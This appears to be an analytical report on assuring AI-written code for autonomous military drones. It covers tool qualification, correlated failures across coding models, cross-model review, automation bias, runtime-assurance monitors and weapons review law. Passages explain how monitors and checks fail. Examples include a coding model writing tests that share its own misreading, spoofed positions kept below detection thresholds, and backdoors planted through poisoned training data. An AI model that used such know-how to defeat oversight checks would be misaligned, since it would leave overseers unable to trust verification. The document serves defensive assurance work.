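A single death counts as "catastrophic" in MIL-STD-882E, while in civil aviation the word normally means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. A boundary module on a light, unarmed drone could therefore have index 1 in the military standard but only Level B in the civil one. A ministry that adopts DO-178C for drones has to restate the effects of failure in terms of harm to people on the ground, since nobody is aboard.

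### Whether a ministry has to trust the coding model

Any tool used to build software might introduce or miss an error. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that a team can rely on it for a particular job. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) summarises the rule that teams must qualify a tool if they intend to rely on its output without fully verifying it by hand. Many teams leave their compiler unqualified, for example, because they test the compiled program anyway.

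AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* distinguishes tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software from tools that could fail to detect one. For Level A software, a tool that could insert an error needs the strictest of five qualification levels, while one that could only miss an error needs one of the two least strict. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says that testing at the strict end is almost as rigorous as for Level A software itself.

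A coding model that writes the boundary module could insert an error. It is unlikely to qualify at the strictest level, because qualification calls for precise requirements for the tool and evidence that it meets them. Nobody has such requirements for a model that turns any English request into code. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) adds that each new version would have to repeat this long and expensive process. Contractors that switch models every few months could not requalify each one in time.

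The practical alternative is to verify everything the model writes. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers AI tools in aviation generally and does not discuss coding models.

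Engineers already treat some conventional code generators this way. Copilot, a language for writing flight monitors that is unrelated to GitHub's assistant of the same name, generates C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) lists faults found in that code, including a program that read outside its allotted memory. A separate verifier checks that each generated program matches its specification, so users do not have to trust the generator.

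A ministry therefore need not trust a coding model if it fully verifies the output. But "fully verified" means that the team completed the required checks, and some faults will get past them. If the checks find 95 per cent of all defects, a module that starts with 8 will keep 0.4 on average, and one that starts with 14 will keep 0.7. If real defects follow the pattern in Improta and colleagues' scan of C code, the same checks would leave almost twice as many in an AI-written module as in a human-written one. The origin of the code therefore still matters after verification, though much less than before.

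### When the model also writes the tests

Suppose the coding model misinterprets the two-second rule and counts from the receiver's latest message of any kind. It writes the stale-clock code, then tests that require this behaviour. Every test passes, and test coverage may be excellent.

DO-330 is more lenient towards checking tools because a fault reaches the aircraft only if someone makes an error and the tool misses it. Suppose a model and an independent tester each misread one requirement in 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same requirement once in 2,500. But if the model also writes the tests, and bases them on the same misreading as the code, a fault gets through for one requirement in 50.

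A ministry should therefore not accept the milder treatment for tests written by the model that wrote the code. A person should check each test against the requirements, or someone else should write the tests. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that each field that adopts DO-330 sets its own criteria for qualifying tools, so a defence ministry could make this a formal rule. The ministry could also insert known faults into the module, including the stale clock, and check whether the tests fail.

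A second session of the same AI model should not count as an independent check, because it has the same training and is likely to misread many of the same sentences as the first. *DO-178C Traceability*, a personal blog post by leocamello, describes independence as verification by "someone or something other than the developer", which, taken literally, might include a new session of the same model.

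A model may even write the requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a system in which fine-tuned language models generate high-level and detailed requirements for airborne software. People then have to compare these requirements with what the ministry wants, as they would with a model-written specification.

### New standards for AI

The main aviation standard on AI, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, started work on it in 2019. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The standard covers aircraft systems implemented with machine learning, so it should help with a vision model aboard a drone, but its stated scope does not cover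 ordinary code that an AI model wrote.

The draft standard ISO 22440, from outside aviation, is more relevant to coding models. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such rules are final, a ministry has to apply the existing tool rules through its contracts.

### The objection from cheap drones

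Critics can argue that these standards are wrong for cheap drones. DO-178C was developed for aircraft that cost millions and carry passengers for decades, while a small attack drone may cost a few hundred dollars and fly once. If the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, software that takes a year to approve will be useless when it arrives, and soldiers may die because they lacked software that worked.

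Defence officials accept part of this argument. *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), a guide from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), treats the move from large, slow deliveries to small, frequent ones as the main challenge in modernising software. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes similar pressure on a US Army safety office, which has been adapting its methods to rapid fielding with limited resources.

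The main reply is that a fault shared by every drone causes more failures in a larger fleet. Suppose the stale clock makes one drone in 2,000 leave its area at some point during its life. This is unlikely to happen to the owner of a single drone, but a state that buys 200,000 should expect it 100 times. MIL-STD-882E describes each level of probability both for an individual item and for a fleet. On the individual scale, the fault would probably rank as "remote", which makes it a serious risk if the hazard is catastrophic. On the fleet scale, 100 cases fit "will occur frequently", which makes the same hazard a high risk.

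Those 100 cases may also happen at about the same time. Worn motors usually fail on one drone at a time, but jamming can trigger the same line of code in every drone in the area within minutes.

Large numbers also spread the cost of checking, because engineers check each version of the software, not each copy. If a thorough check of the boundary module costs $2 million, that is $20,000 per aircraft for a fleet of 100, but $10 per drone for 200,000 drones. The objection is stronger when the software changes often. If the contractor changed the module every week and repeated the whole check each time, checking would cost $104 million a year, or $520 per drone if 200,000 were built that year. That could exceed the price of the drone.

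A ministry can avoid most of this cost by keeping the boundary module small and changing it rarely, while the contractor updates other software around it. This works best for hazards that the module fully controls. Some frequently changing software, such as the route planner, will still need strict checks because of hazards inside the approved area.

Rigorous checks on small-drone software are technically feasible. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports using formal verification on a drone's collision-avoidance software and measuring its test coverage against the Level B requirements. Coverage is only one part of compliance, so the paper does not show that a manufacturer could afford to meet the whole standard. AI may lower the cost of some of the work, including formal proofs.

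The objection holds for some drones. The worst failure of a light, unarmed scout that flies only over empty ground may be the loss of the drone itself, in which case MIL-STD-882E would require only safety-specific testing. If troops urgently need an armed drone, a commander may reasonably decide that waiting is more dangerous than using software with unfinished checks. The standard allows this if the responsible official formally accepts the risk and the users' representative agrees.

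## Independent layers of checking, before and during flight

Every check misses some flaws, however strict the standard that requires it. Ministries therefore use layered oversight, putting several checks between a flaw and the harm it could do so that one can catch what another misses. For the boundary-and-abort module, the layers might be a code review, a test campaign and a second monitor aboard the drone. A new layer helps much less if it misses the same flaws as the existing ones.

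### Three checks that each miss 30 per cent

Suppose the module goes through three checks, and each misses 30 per cent of flaws. If the misses are independent, knowing that one check missed a flaw says nothing about whether the others will miss it too. The share of flaws that gets past all three is then

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of flaws are invisible to all three checks. Each check still misses 30 per cent in total, so it misses 20 of the other 90 in every hundred. If those misses are independent, the combined miss rate is

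0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

Four times as many flaws get through, although each check performs exactly as well as before when measured alone.

A fourth check with the same blind spot would lower the figure only to 10.2 per cent, and no number of such checks could bring it below 10 per cent. A fourth check that misses 60 per cent of all flaws, independently of the others, would lower it to 6.6 per cent. A mediocre check that works differently can therefore lower the figure more than a good one that shares the others' blind spot.

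The checks could easily all miss the stale clock for the same reason. If the programmer, the reviewer and the tester all take "two seconds old" to mean two seconds since the latest message, none of them will notice the fault. A ministry can look for such shared blind spots by running all its checks on the same set of planted flaws and counting how many flaws they all miss. This only works for the kinds of flaw that somebody thinks to plant.

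### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. The best-known test of the idea is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases.

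Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct answers in more than 99 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of these, eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Many of the students had made similar mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification. The common faults they analysed appeared at both universities, so shared classes could not explain them.

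The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that the method may still work but may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts.

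Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is far larger than the second.

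Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across every possible group of three. However, one very bad version caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good versions can outvote it. Groups of three that failed at all did so on about 416 cases on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty version. Voting therefore protected well against a mistake that only one version made, but hardly at all against one that two of the three shared.

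A ministry could use two versions of the boundary module more cautiously, by comparing their outputs and ordering "return" whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement in the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. This would catch the stale clock if only one version had it. It would also bring some drones home because of harmless rounding differences.

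The ministry could not practically prove by testing that two versions almost never fail together. If each version fails on one mission in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one mission in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that joint failures are that rare, the ministry would need about three million missions without one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

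### How alike the models' mistakes are

Ron and colleagues used one specification, which had been public for decades. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. About 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 72 per cent did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a concern for the boundary module, whose most dangerous faults involve unusual inputs.

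A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 per cent of that gain. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and changing the programming language helped less than changing the model. A contractor that prompts one model in five different ways therefore gains very little independence. Most of the models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

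Models also share mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

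The two studies disagree about what happens as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that better models have more errors in common, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger coding models failed in ways less similar to the others. The studies measured different things, and errors on multiple-choice questions may not predict errors in code. For now, a ministry has no good reason to expect the next generation of models to be either more or less independent, so it has to measure the independence of the models it plans to use.

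### One model reviewing another's code

Sandelin proposes having one model review code written by another. He argues that a model reviewing its own code cannot catch its systematic blind spots. This is a good argument against relying on same-model review, but it doesn't show that a different model lacks those blind spots. Sandelin also warns of a "monoculture" in which nearly all coding tools run on three or four underlying models with overlapping training data. To the extent that he is right, different models may share blind spots, which would make his proposal less effective.

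Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews on 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43 per cent of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57 per cent. In the mixed pair, Claude's review found 37 per cent and GPT-5.4's found 43 per cent. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 64 per cent.

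The comparison does not show that the difference between the models caused the improvement. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining gap could be chance. GPT-5.4 may also have been a better reviewer. Claude had the highest score of any model on the ten code modules, counting both errors found and false alarms. Song also discloses serious problems with the data. No raw output from the Claude reviews survives, and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, although many of those reviews were in English. This may have exaggerated the mixed pair's advantage.

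Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured whether review led to better programs. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem, and a reviewer then read it and returned a final version without running the code. The table shows the share of 116 problems solved:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
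| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. It was much more useful when it reviewed its own programs, although a shared blind spot should have made this less effective. In this experiment, how good the writer and reviewer were seems to have mattered more than whether they were different models.

The damage came from letting the reviewer rewrite the program. A ministry can avoid most of it by having the reviewing model report objections, which a person or a test confirms before anyone changes the code. False objections will still take up time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines how models overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements, and notes that models acting as judges may favour work that resembles their own.

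The case for cross-model review is stronger against planted flaws. Tampering with one company's training process does not alter another's, so there is no particular reason to expect the second company's model to overlook the flaw. This protection is weaker if the attacker poisoned public web pages that both companies used. None of these experiments tested planted backdoors, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

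Cross-model review is therefore a worthwhile and cheap extra layer, provided the ministry tests the particular pair of models on planted faults like the stale clock. It should not replace a human reviewer, because even Song's mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the planted errors.

### Human reviewers as a layer

Human reviewers are imperfect too, and the evidence usually quoted about them is easy to misread. Sandelin gives an average detection rate of 33 per cent among thirty developers and an eightfold improvement when reviewers were told to focus on security. These figures probably come from different experiments, although they look like results of one. A detection rate of 33 per cent could not rise eightfold, because it would exceed 100 per cent.

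The first figure probably comes from *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013). A research paper reposted by HackerNoon describes that study as a controlled experiment in which developers had to identify vulnerable code injected into Anchor CMS, a web application. If this is Sandelin's source, the developers reached 33 per cent after being told to look for security flaws, and a ministry could not expect to improve that figure much by giving the same instruction.

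The factor of eight probably comes from *Less is More* (2022), an experiment on vulnerability detection with 150 valid participants. Sandelin does not say whether the factor multiplies the share of reviewers who found a flaw or the odds of finding it. If 10 per cent of reviewers find a flaw without the instruction, 80 per cent would find it with the instruction under the first reading and 47 per cent under the second.

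Few code reviewers seem to think about security unless prompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, what they look for during code review, and only 9 mentioned security. When the survey then raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

These studies concern security flaws, mostly in ordinary software, so they are weak evidence about how well an aviation engineer would review flight code. They still suggest giving reviewers specific questions. For example, a reviewer of the boundary module should have to explain what happens when the receiver sends messages without positions. An instruction to look for security flaws might draw attention away from the stale clock, which can cause harm without an attacker.

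Adding reviewers helps, but several reviewers can still miss many flaws. If each found a third of the flaws and their misses were independent, three reviewers would together miss about 30 per cent. They would miss more if some flaws were hard for everyone to see.

### Automation bias

A human reviewer is less independent when she knows what the machine has concluded, because people tend to defer to automated output. Sandelin cites a review of 74 studies, in fields from aviation to healthcare, that consistently found this tendency, known as automation bias. He suggests that a developer reading AI-written code stops checking whether it is correct and checks only whether it looks wrong. Such a developer could miss the stale clock in the boundary module, because the module's code does not look wrong.

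Suppose an automated review misses 30 per cent of flaws, and a person working alone also misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, 9 per cent of flaws get past both. But if the person relaxes after seeing that the automated review found nothing, and misses 60 per cent of the remaining flaws, 18 per cent get past both. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal this increase.

Sandelin also cites a Stanford study in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security. Trust in AI was 4.0 out of 5 among those who wrote the least secure code and 1.5 among those who wrote the most secure. Weaker programmers may both trust the tool more and write worse code, so this difference does not establish that trust caused the flaws.

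*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) linked 156 actions by developers working with a model to "instant gratification", and the developers later reversed 46 of them. One participant pasted in ChatGPT's code while unsure that it would work, and it broke the program's interface. The study also recorded 31 actions in which developers favoured their own ideas over the model's, and they reversed a larger share of those. Simply telling reviewers to distrust the model could therefore replace one bias with another.

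Human reviewers would do better to write down their own findings before they see the automated review. A ministry can also occasionally insert known faults into the code and measure how many reviewers catch them. Both steps take time, and reviewers under a deadline will be tempted to skip the first.

The same bias can affect the operator during a flight. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) warns that operators may rely too heavily on AI recommendations, and notes that one person may have to supervise several aircraft at once. Jamming may also cut the operator off from the drone, in which case the drone needs its own layer of checks.

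### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance is a separate monitor that watches the system in operation and switches to a safe behaviour when a limit is about to be broken. It needs a complex controller that does the useful work, a simple backup that can always keep the aircraft safe, and a rule for switching between them. On the drone in the running example, the mission autonomy software is the complex controller and the boundary-and-abort module contains the rest:

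1. The mission software proposes a manoeuvre.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed, and calculates whether the backup could still keep the drone inside the area if it took over later.
3. If it could, the monitor issues "continue" and the manoeuvre goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the switch cuts off the mission software, and the backup turns the drone inward or flies it home.
5. When the drone is safe again, the switch may hand control back.

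The switching rule is the inequality from the specification, under which the drone in the earlier example turns inward 80 metres from the edge. The switch must happen before the drone reaches the edge because the backup needs room to turn. Returning control requires a margin too. If the module took control at 80 metres and returned it at 81, the mission software could fly straight back towards the edge, and the two would keep swapping control. A better rule might wait until the drone is 120 metres inside the edge.

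The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy. It notes that the wrapper can work with any algorithm that meets its interface, however complex. The boundary check would therefore be the same whether the mission software was handwritten, AI-written or a trained network. The guidebook also recommends the method for test flights, because testers can try riskier behaviour when a reliable backup is ready to take over.

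The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System applies the same principle to a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server is a simpler system of this kind. It blocks out-of-bounds commands but does not fly a recovery manoeuvre. In the main simulated campaigns, it refused every such command from a model.

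Runtime assurance on aircraft also has an industry standard, ASTM F3269-21. According to the Lieber Institute, private developers have built runtime assurance "aligned with" this standard into their mission software. "Aligned with" does not mean that anyone independent has checked their compliance, so a ministry should ask for the evidence.

### Why the monitor needs a different author

Suppose the same coding model writes the mission software and the boundary module, and makes the stale-clock error in both. When the receiver loses its signal, the mission software steers by an old position and the module approves the result, so a single error defeats both layers.

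A different person or model should therefore write the monitor, preferably without having seen the mission software. The monitor should also use different libraries, because a faulty geometry library would give both programs the same wrong distance to the edge. Separate authors can still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. It helps to tell the monitor's author that the drone must never leave its area, rather than provide the mission software's detailed requirements, which may contain errors.

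The boundary module could have its own monitor, a few lines of code that read the measurement time directly from the receiver's data and order "return" if the module issues "continue" with a position more than two seconds old. This would catch the stale clock in flight. The monitor could itself be faulty, but it is small enough for several people to check thoroughly and for engineers to prove correct. The guidebook warns that every monitor adds complexity, uses computing power and needs verification and validation too.

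### The limits of runtime assurance

A monitor can switch when nothing is wrong. The boundary module checks the position ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Even if only one check in a million gave a false alarm, about 3.5 per cent of flight hours would contain at least one. With 200 drones in the air, about seven would turn back unnecessarily every hour. Requiring several bad readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real problems, so the drone would have to start its turn further from the edge.

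An enemy can also trigger switches. If jamming pushes the error bound above 50 metres, every drone in the area will go home, as specified. Soldiers who depend on those drones might prefer a higher limit, and people living just outside the boundary might prefer a lower one. Whoever writes the monitor should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

Bad sensor data can defeat the monitor without causing a switch. If the mission software and the module use the same satellite receiver, a spoofed signal will give both a false position, whoever wrote them. The inertial sensors can reveal the error, but they drift, so the monitor can detect a false position only when it differs from the inertial estimate by more than the expected drift. An attacker might move the false position slowly enough to stay below that threshold.

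The hardest problem is finding a limit to monitor. The guidebook describes defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. The edge of an approved area is an unusually easy case, because the module can compare a distance with a numerical limit.

Holding fire is a safe backup for the drone, but nobody can write a simple rule that detects when its vision model has mistaken a tractor for a tank. Blocking attacks when the model's confidence is low would not catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Having a second vision model check the first could help, but models trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistakes, and an enemy would design decoys to deceive both.

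The Lieber Institute presents runtime assurance as a concrete way to meet legal expectations of predictability and control. This is reasonable for limits on where and when a drone may attack, and a monitor can also block an attack after an abort order. But these limits don't prevent a drone from attacking a tractor it mistakes for a tank at a permitted place and time.

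## Test, legal review and approval before fielding

Before a drone enters service, lawyers, testers and senior officials must decide between them where and how often they would tolerate it mistaking a tractor for a tank.

A hypothetical drone searches a ten-kilometre square for one model of tank and attacks without human approval. A vision model recognises the tanks, and a boundary-and-abort module that a coding model wrote keeps the drone inside the square.

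### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review covers the weapon's expected use, not every way it could be misused. Each state chooses its own procedure and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews under its own policy.

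A legal reviewer asks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. A drone with an ordinary warhead usually passes both tests easily. The reviewer also asks whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target, which is harder to answer when software aims it.

The lawyer reviewing an artillery shell needs to know how far from the aim point the shells tend to land, but for the drone needs to know how often the vision model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank and how many civilian vehicles the drone will meet. Suppose the model recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of tractors for tanks. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 tractors, the drones would attack 95 tanks and one tractor. In a farming district with 10 tanks and 500 tractors, they would attack nine or ten tanks and about five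 tractors. Roughly one attack in three would then hit a tractor, although the model's error rates are the same as on the range.

The law of war sets no acceptable percentage, so the lawyer has to judge the figures against a stated use, including the terrain, the targets and the length of the mission. The same drone might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful among farms. The lawyer can also approve it with conditions, for example that it searches only squares without farms.

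That condition depends on the boundary module. If the module has the stale clock, the drone can leave the square and the legal conclusion no longer applies. No one should expect the lawyer to find this fault in the code, but the lawyer does need a list of the limits the approval relies on, evidence that each one works, a description of what the drone does when its radio link fails, and the hash of the version the testers flew.

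### Two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires thorough verification and realistic testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the department buys it. The tests must include an adaptive enemy and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. The directive also requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies such a weapon.

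An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For most projects, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A prototype that goes into operational use counts as fielded, so it needs the second review too.

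At the first review, the officials mostly check the design and the plans. The drone must allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. For the tank-hunting drone, the boundary module would be the main evidence that engagements stay within the intended area. The officials also confirm that a preliminary legal review exists, which is useful because legal objections cost much less to address at this stage.

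The second review concerns what testers have demonstrated. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they understand. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and how forces use the weapon. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive therefore treats the ability to change software quickly as a safety feature, although each change can introduce new faults.

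The directive calls for programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level, while meeting mission objectives. It gives no figure, so the three officials have to decide whether it is acceptable for one attack in three, or one in a hundred, to strike a tractor. To decide well, they need a good estimate of how many tractors the drone will encounter.

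### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer.

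The tank-hunting drone fits none of these, so it needs both reviews. A drone with terminal guidance needs neither, because it is semi-autonomous.

The third exemption appears to cover an interceptor that escorts reconnaissance drones and shoots down enemy drones without an operator's approval, as long as an operator watches and can stop it. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer stop it. But the directive defines supervision by whether designers built in the ability to intervene, so the interceptor arguably remains exempt. A ministry could require the interceptor to stop choosing new targets after, say, 30 seconds without a link, but an enemy could then disarm the escort by jamming it.

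In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. However, the waiver clause covers only the senior reviews, not the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which appear elsewhere in the directive. A drone that enters service under a waiver should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, even though the three officials have not confirmed that either is adequate.

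Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The vagueness of "appropriate" and "acceptable" supports part of that criticism. But the directive at least makes identifiable people responsible for interpreting those words in each case.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. It also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters. No updated directive is known to have been published by early November, so the January 2023 version remains the latest available, though the department may have an unpublished revision.

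The order says little about what a new directive would contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the memorandum's general policy, which includes faster adoption and rigorous testing. It does not mention the senior reviews, the exemptions or the waiver.

The memorandum also directed the department and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Common methods would let officials compare drones. At present, one contractor might measure its error rate on clear summer photographs and another on blurred winter ones, so the lower rate would show very little. But two White House officials review the methods first, and the methods are to be published only "where appropriate". No published version is known. Contractors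 and allied ministries need to see the methods to check their own software against them.

### Testing a component nobody can read

While engineers are still building a system, developmental testing checks whether it meets its requirements. Operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out operational and live-fire testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

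For a vision model, the manual's most important requirement is a set of test pictures that the developers never see, because they could otherwise tune the model until it does well on those pictures and still fails on others. The pictures must be absent from the training data and represent real operations, and should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. By the same calculation as for the test missions, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the model mistakes fewer than 1 per cent of tractors for tanks would require testing it on 299 varied pictures of tractors, with no mistakes.

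The programme manager must also ensure that testers have access to the training data and the trained model. Testers can then reproduce the contractor's figures and construct pictures that deceive the model, as an enemy might, although having the weights does not explain why the model classified a tractor as a tank. Live-fire tests must include such deception and poisoned data. Short documents called model cards and data cards record the model's limitations and how its developers collected and used the data.

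The manual also covers the period after fielding. The programme needs criteria for when to retest, and testers must support alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance falls.

However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until methods for testing them mature. It therefore does not cover agents like those that dogfight in the X-62A programme, or a language model that runs inside a targeting platform. These are among the hardest components to test, and a programme that uses them has to work out its own way to test them.

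The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing offers advice rather than rules. It recommends a runtime wrapper and continued testing after fielding, but the manual's hidden pictures are more useful for target recognition.

Programmes do not always follow guidance on monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said that their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that teaches those principles had authority to hire ten people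 in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts.

### British, Swedish and international rules

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a treaty obligation. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence also published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. The directive applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI to systems from planning to use, and requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation.

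The American Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, even if they contain no AI, while the British JSP 936 covers systems that use AI, even if they are not weapons. Of the two, only JSP 936 covers an unarmed scout drone with a vision model. An armed drone that follows hand-written rules clearly falls under Directive 3000.09 but may not fall under JSP 936. A ministry that wanted its rules to cover both drones would need both criteria.

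Sweden differs mainly in who carries out the legal review. Since the 1970s, a government-appointed delegation with legal, military, medical and technical expertise has examined weapons projects. Defence authorities must report their projects to the delegation. If it finds a problem, it can urge them to change the design, consider another weapon or restrict the weapon's use. Its members can object more easily because they do not depend on the project's success. But like any other reviewers, they need reliable error rates to assess a vision model.

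No international body sets a common standard for these reviews. In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which repeat the duty to review new weapons but don't describe how to examine software. As of 10 November 2026, the convention's next review conference was scheduled to open on 16 November. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a stricter rule.

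### Whether any of these rules asks who wrote the code

Article 36, Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 do not require anyone to identify who or what wrote a system's code. Of the American rules described so far, only the Department of War's software instruction does, through its record of the models used.

The manual contrasts conventional systems, in which people code the decision logic by hand, with AI-enabled systems, which derive it from training data. AI-written code fits neither description. The boundary module has fixed logic that anyone can read, but nobody coded it by hand. The manual's exclusion of generative AI should not apply to the module, because the model that wrote it is not aboard the drone. A programme office in a hurry might read the exclusion differently, so a sentence clarifying this would improve the manual.

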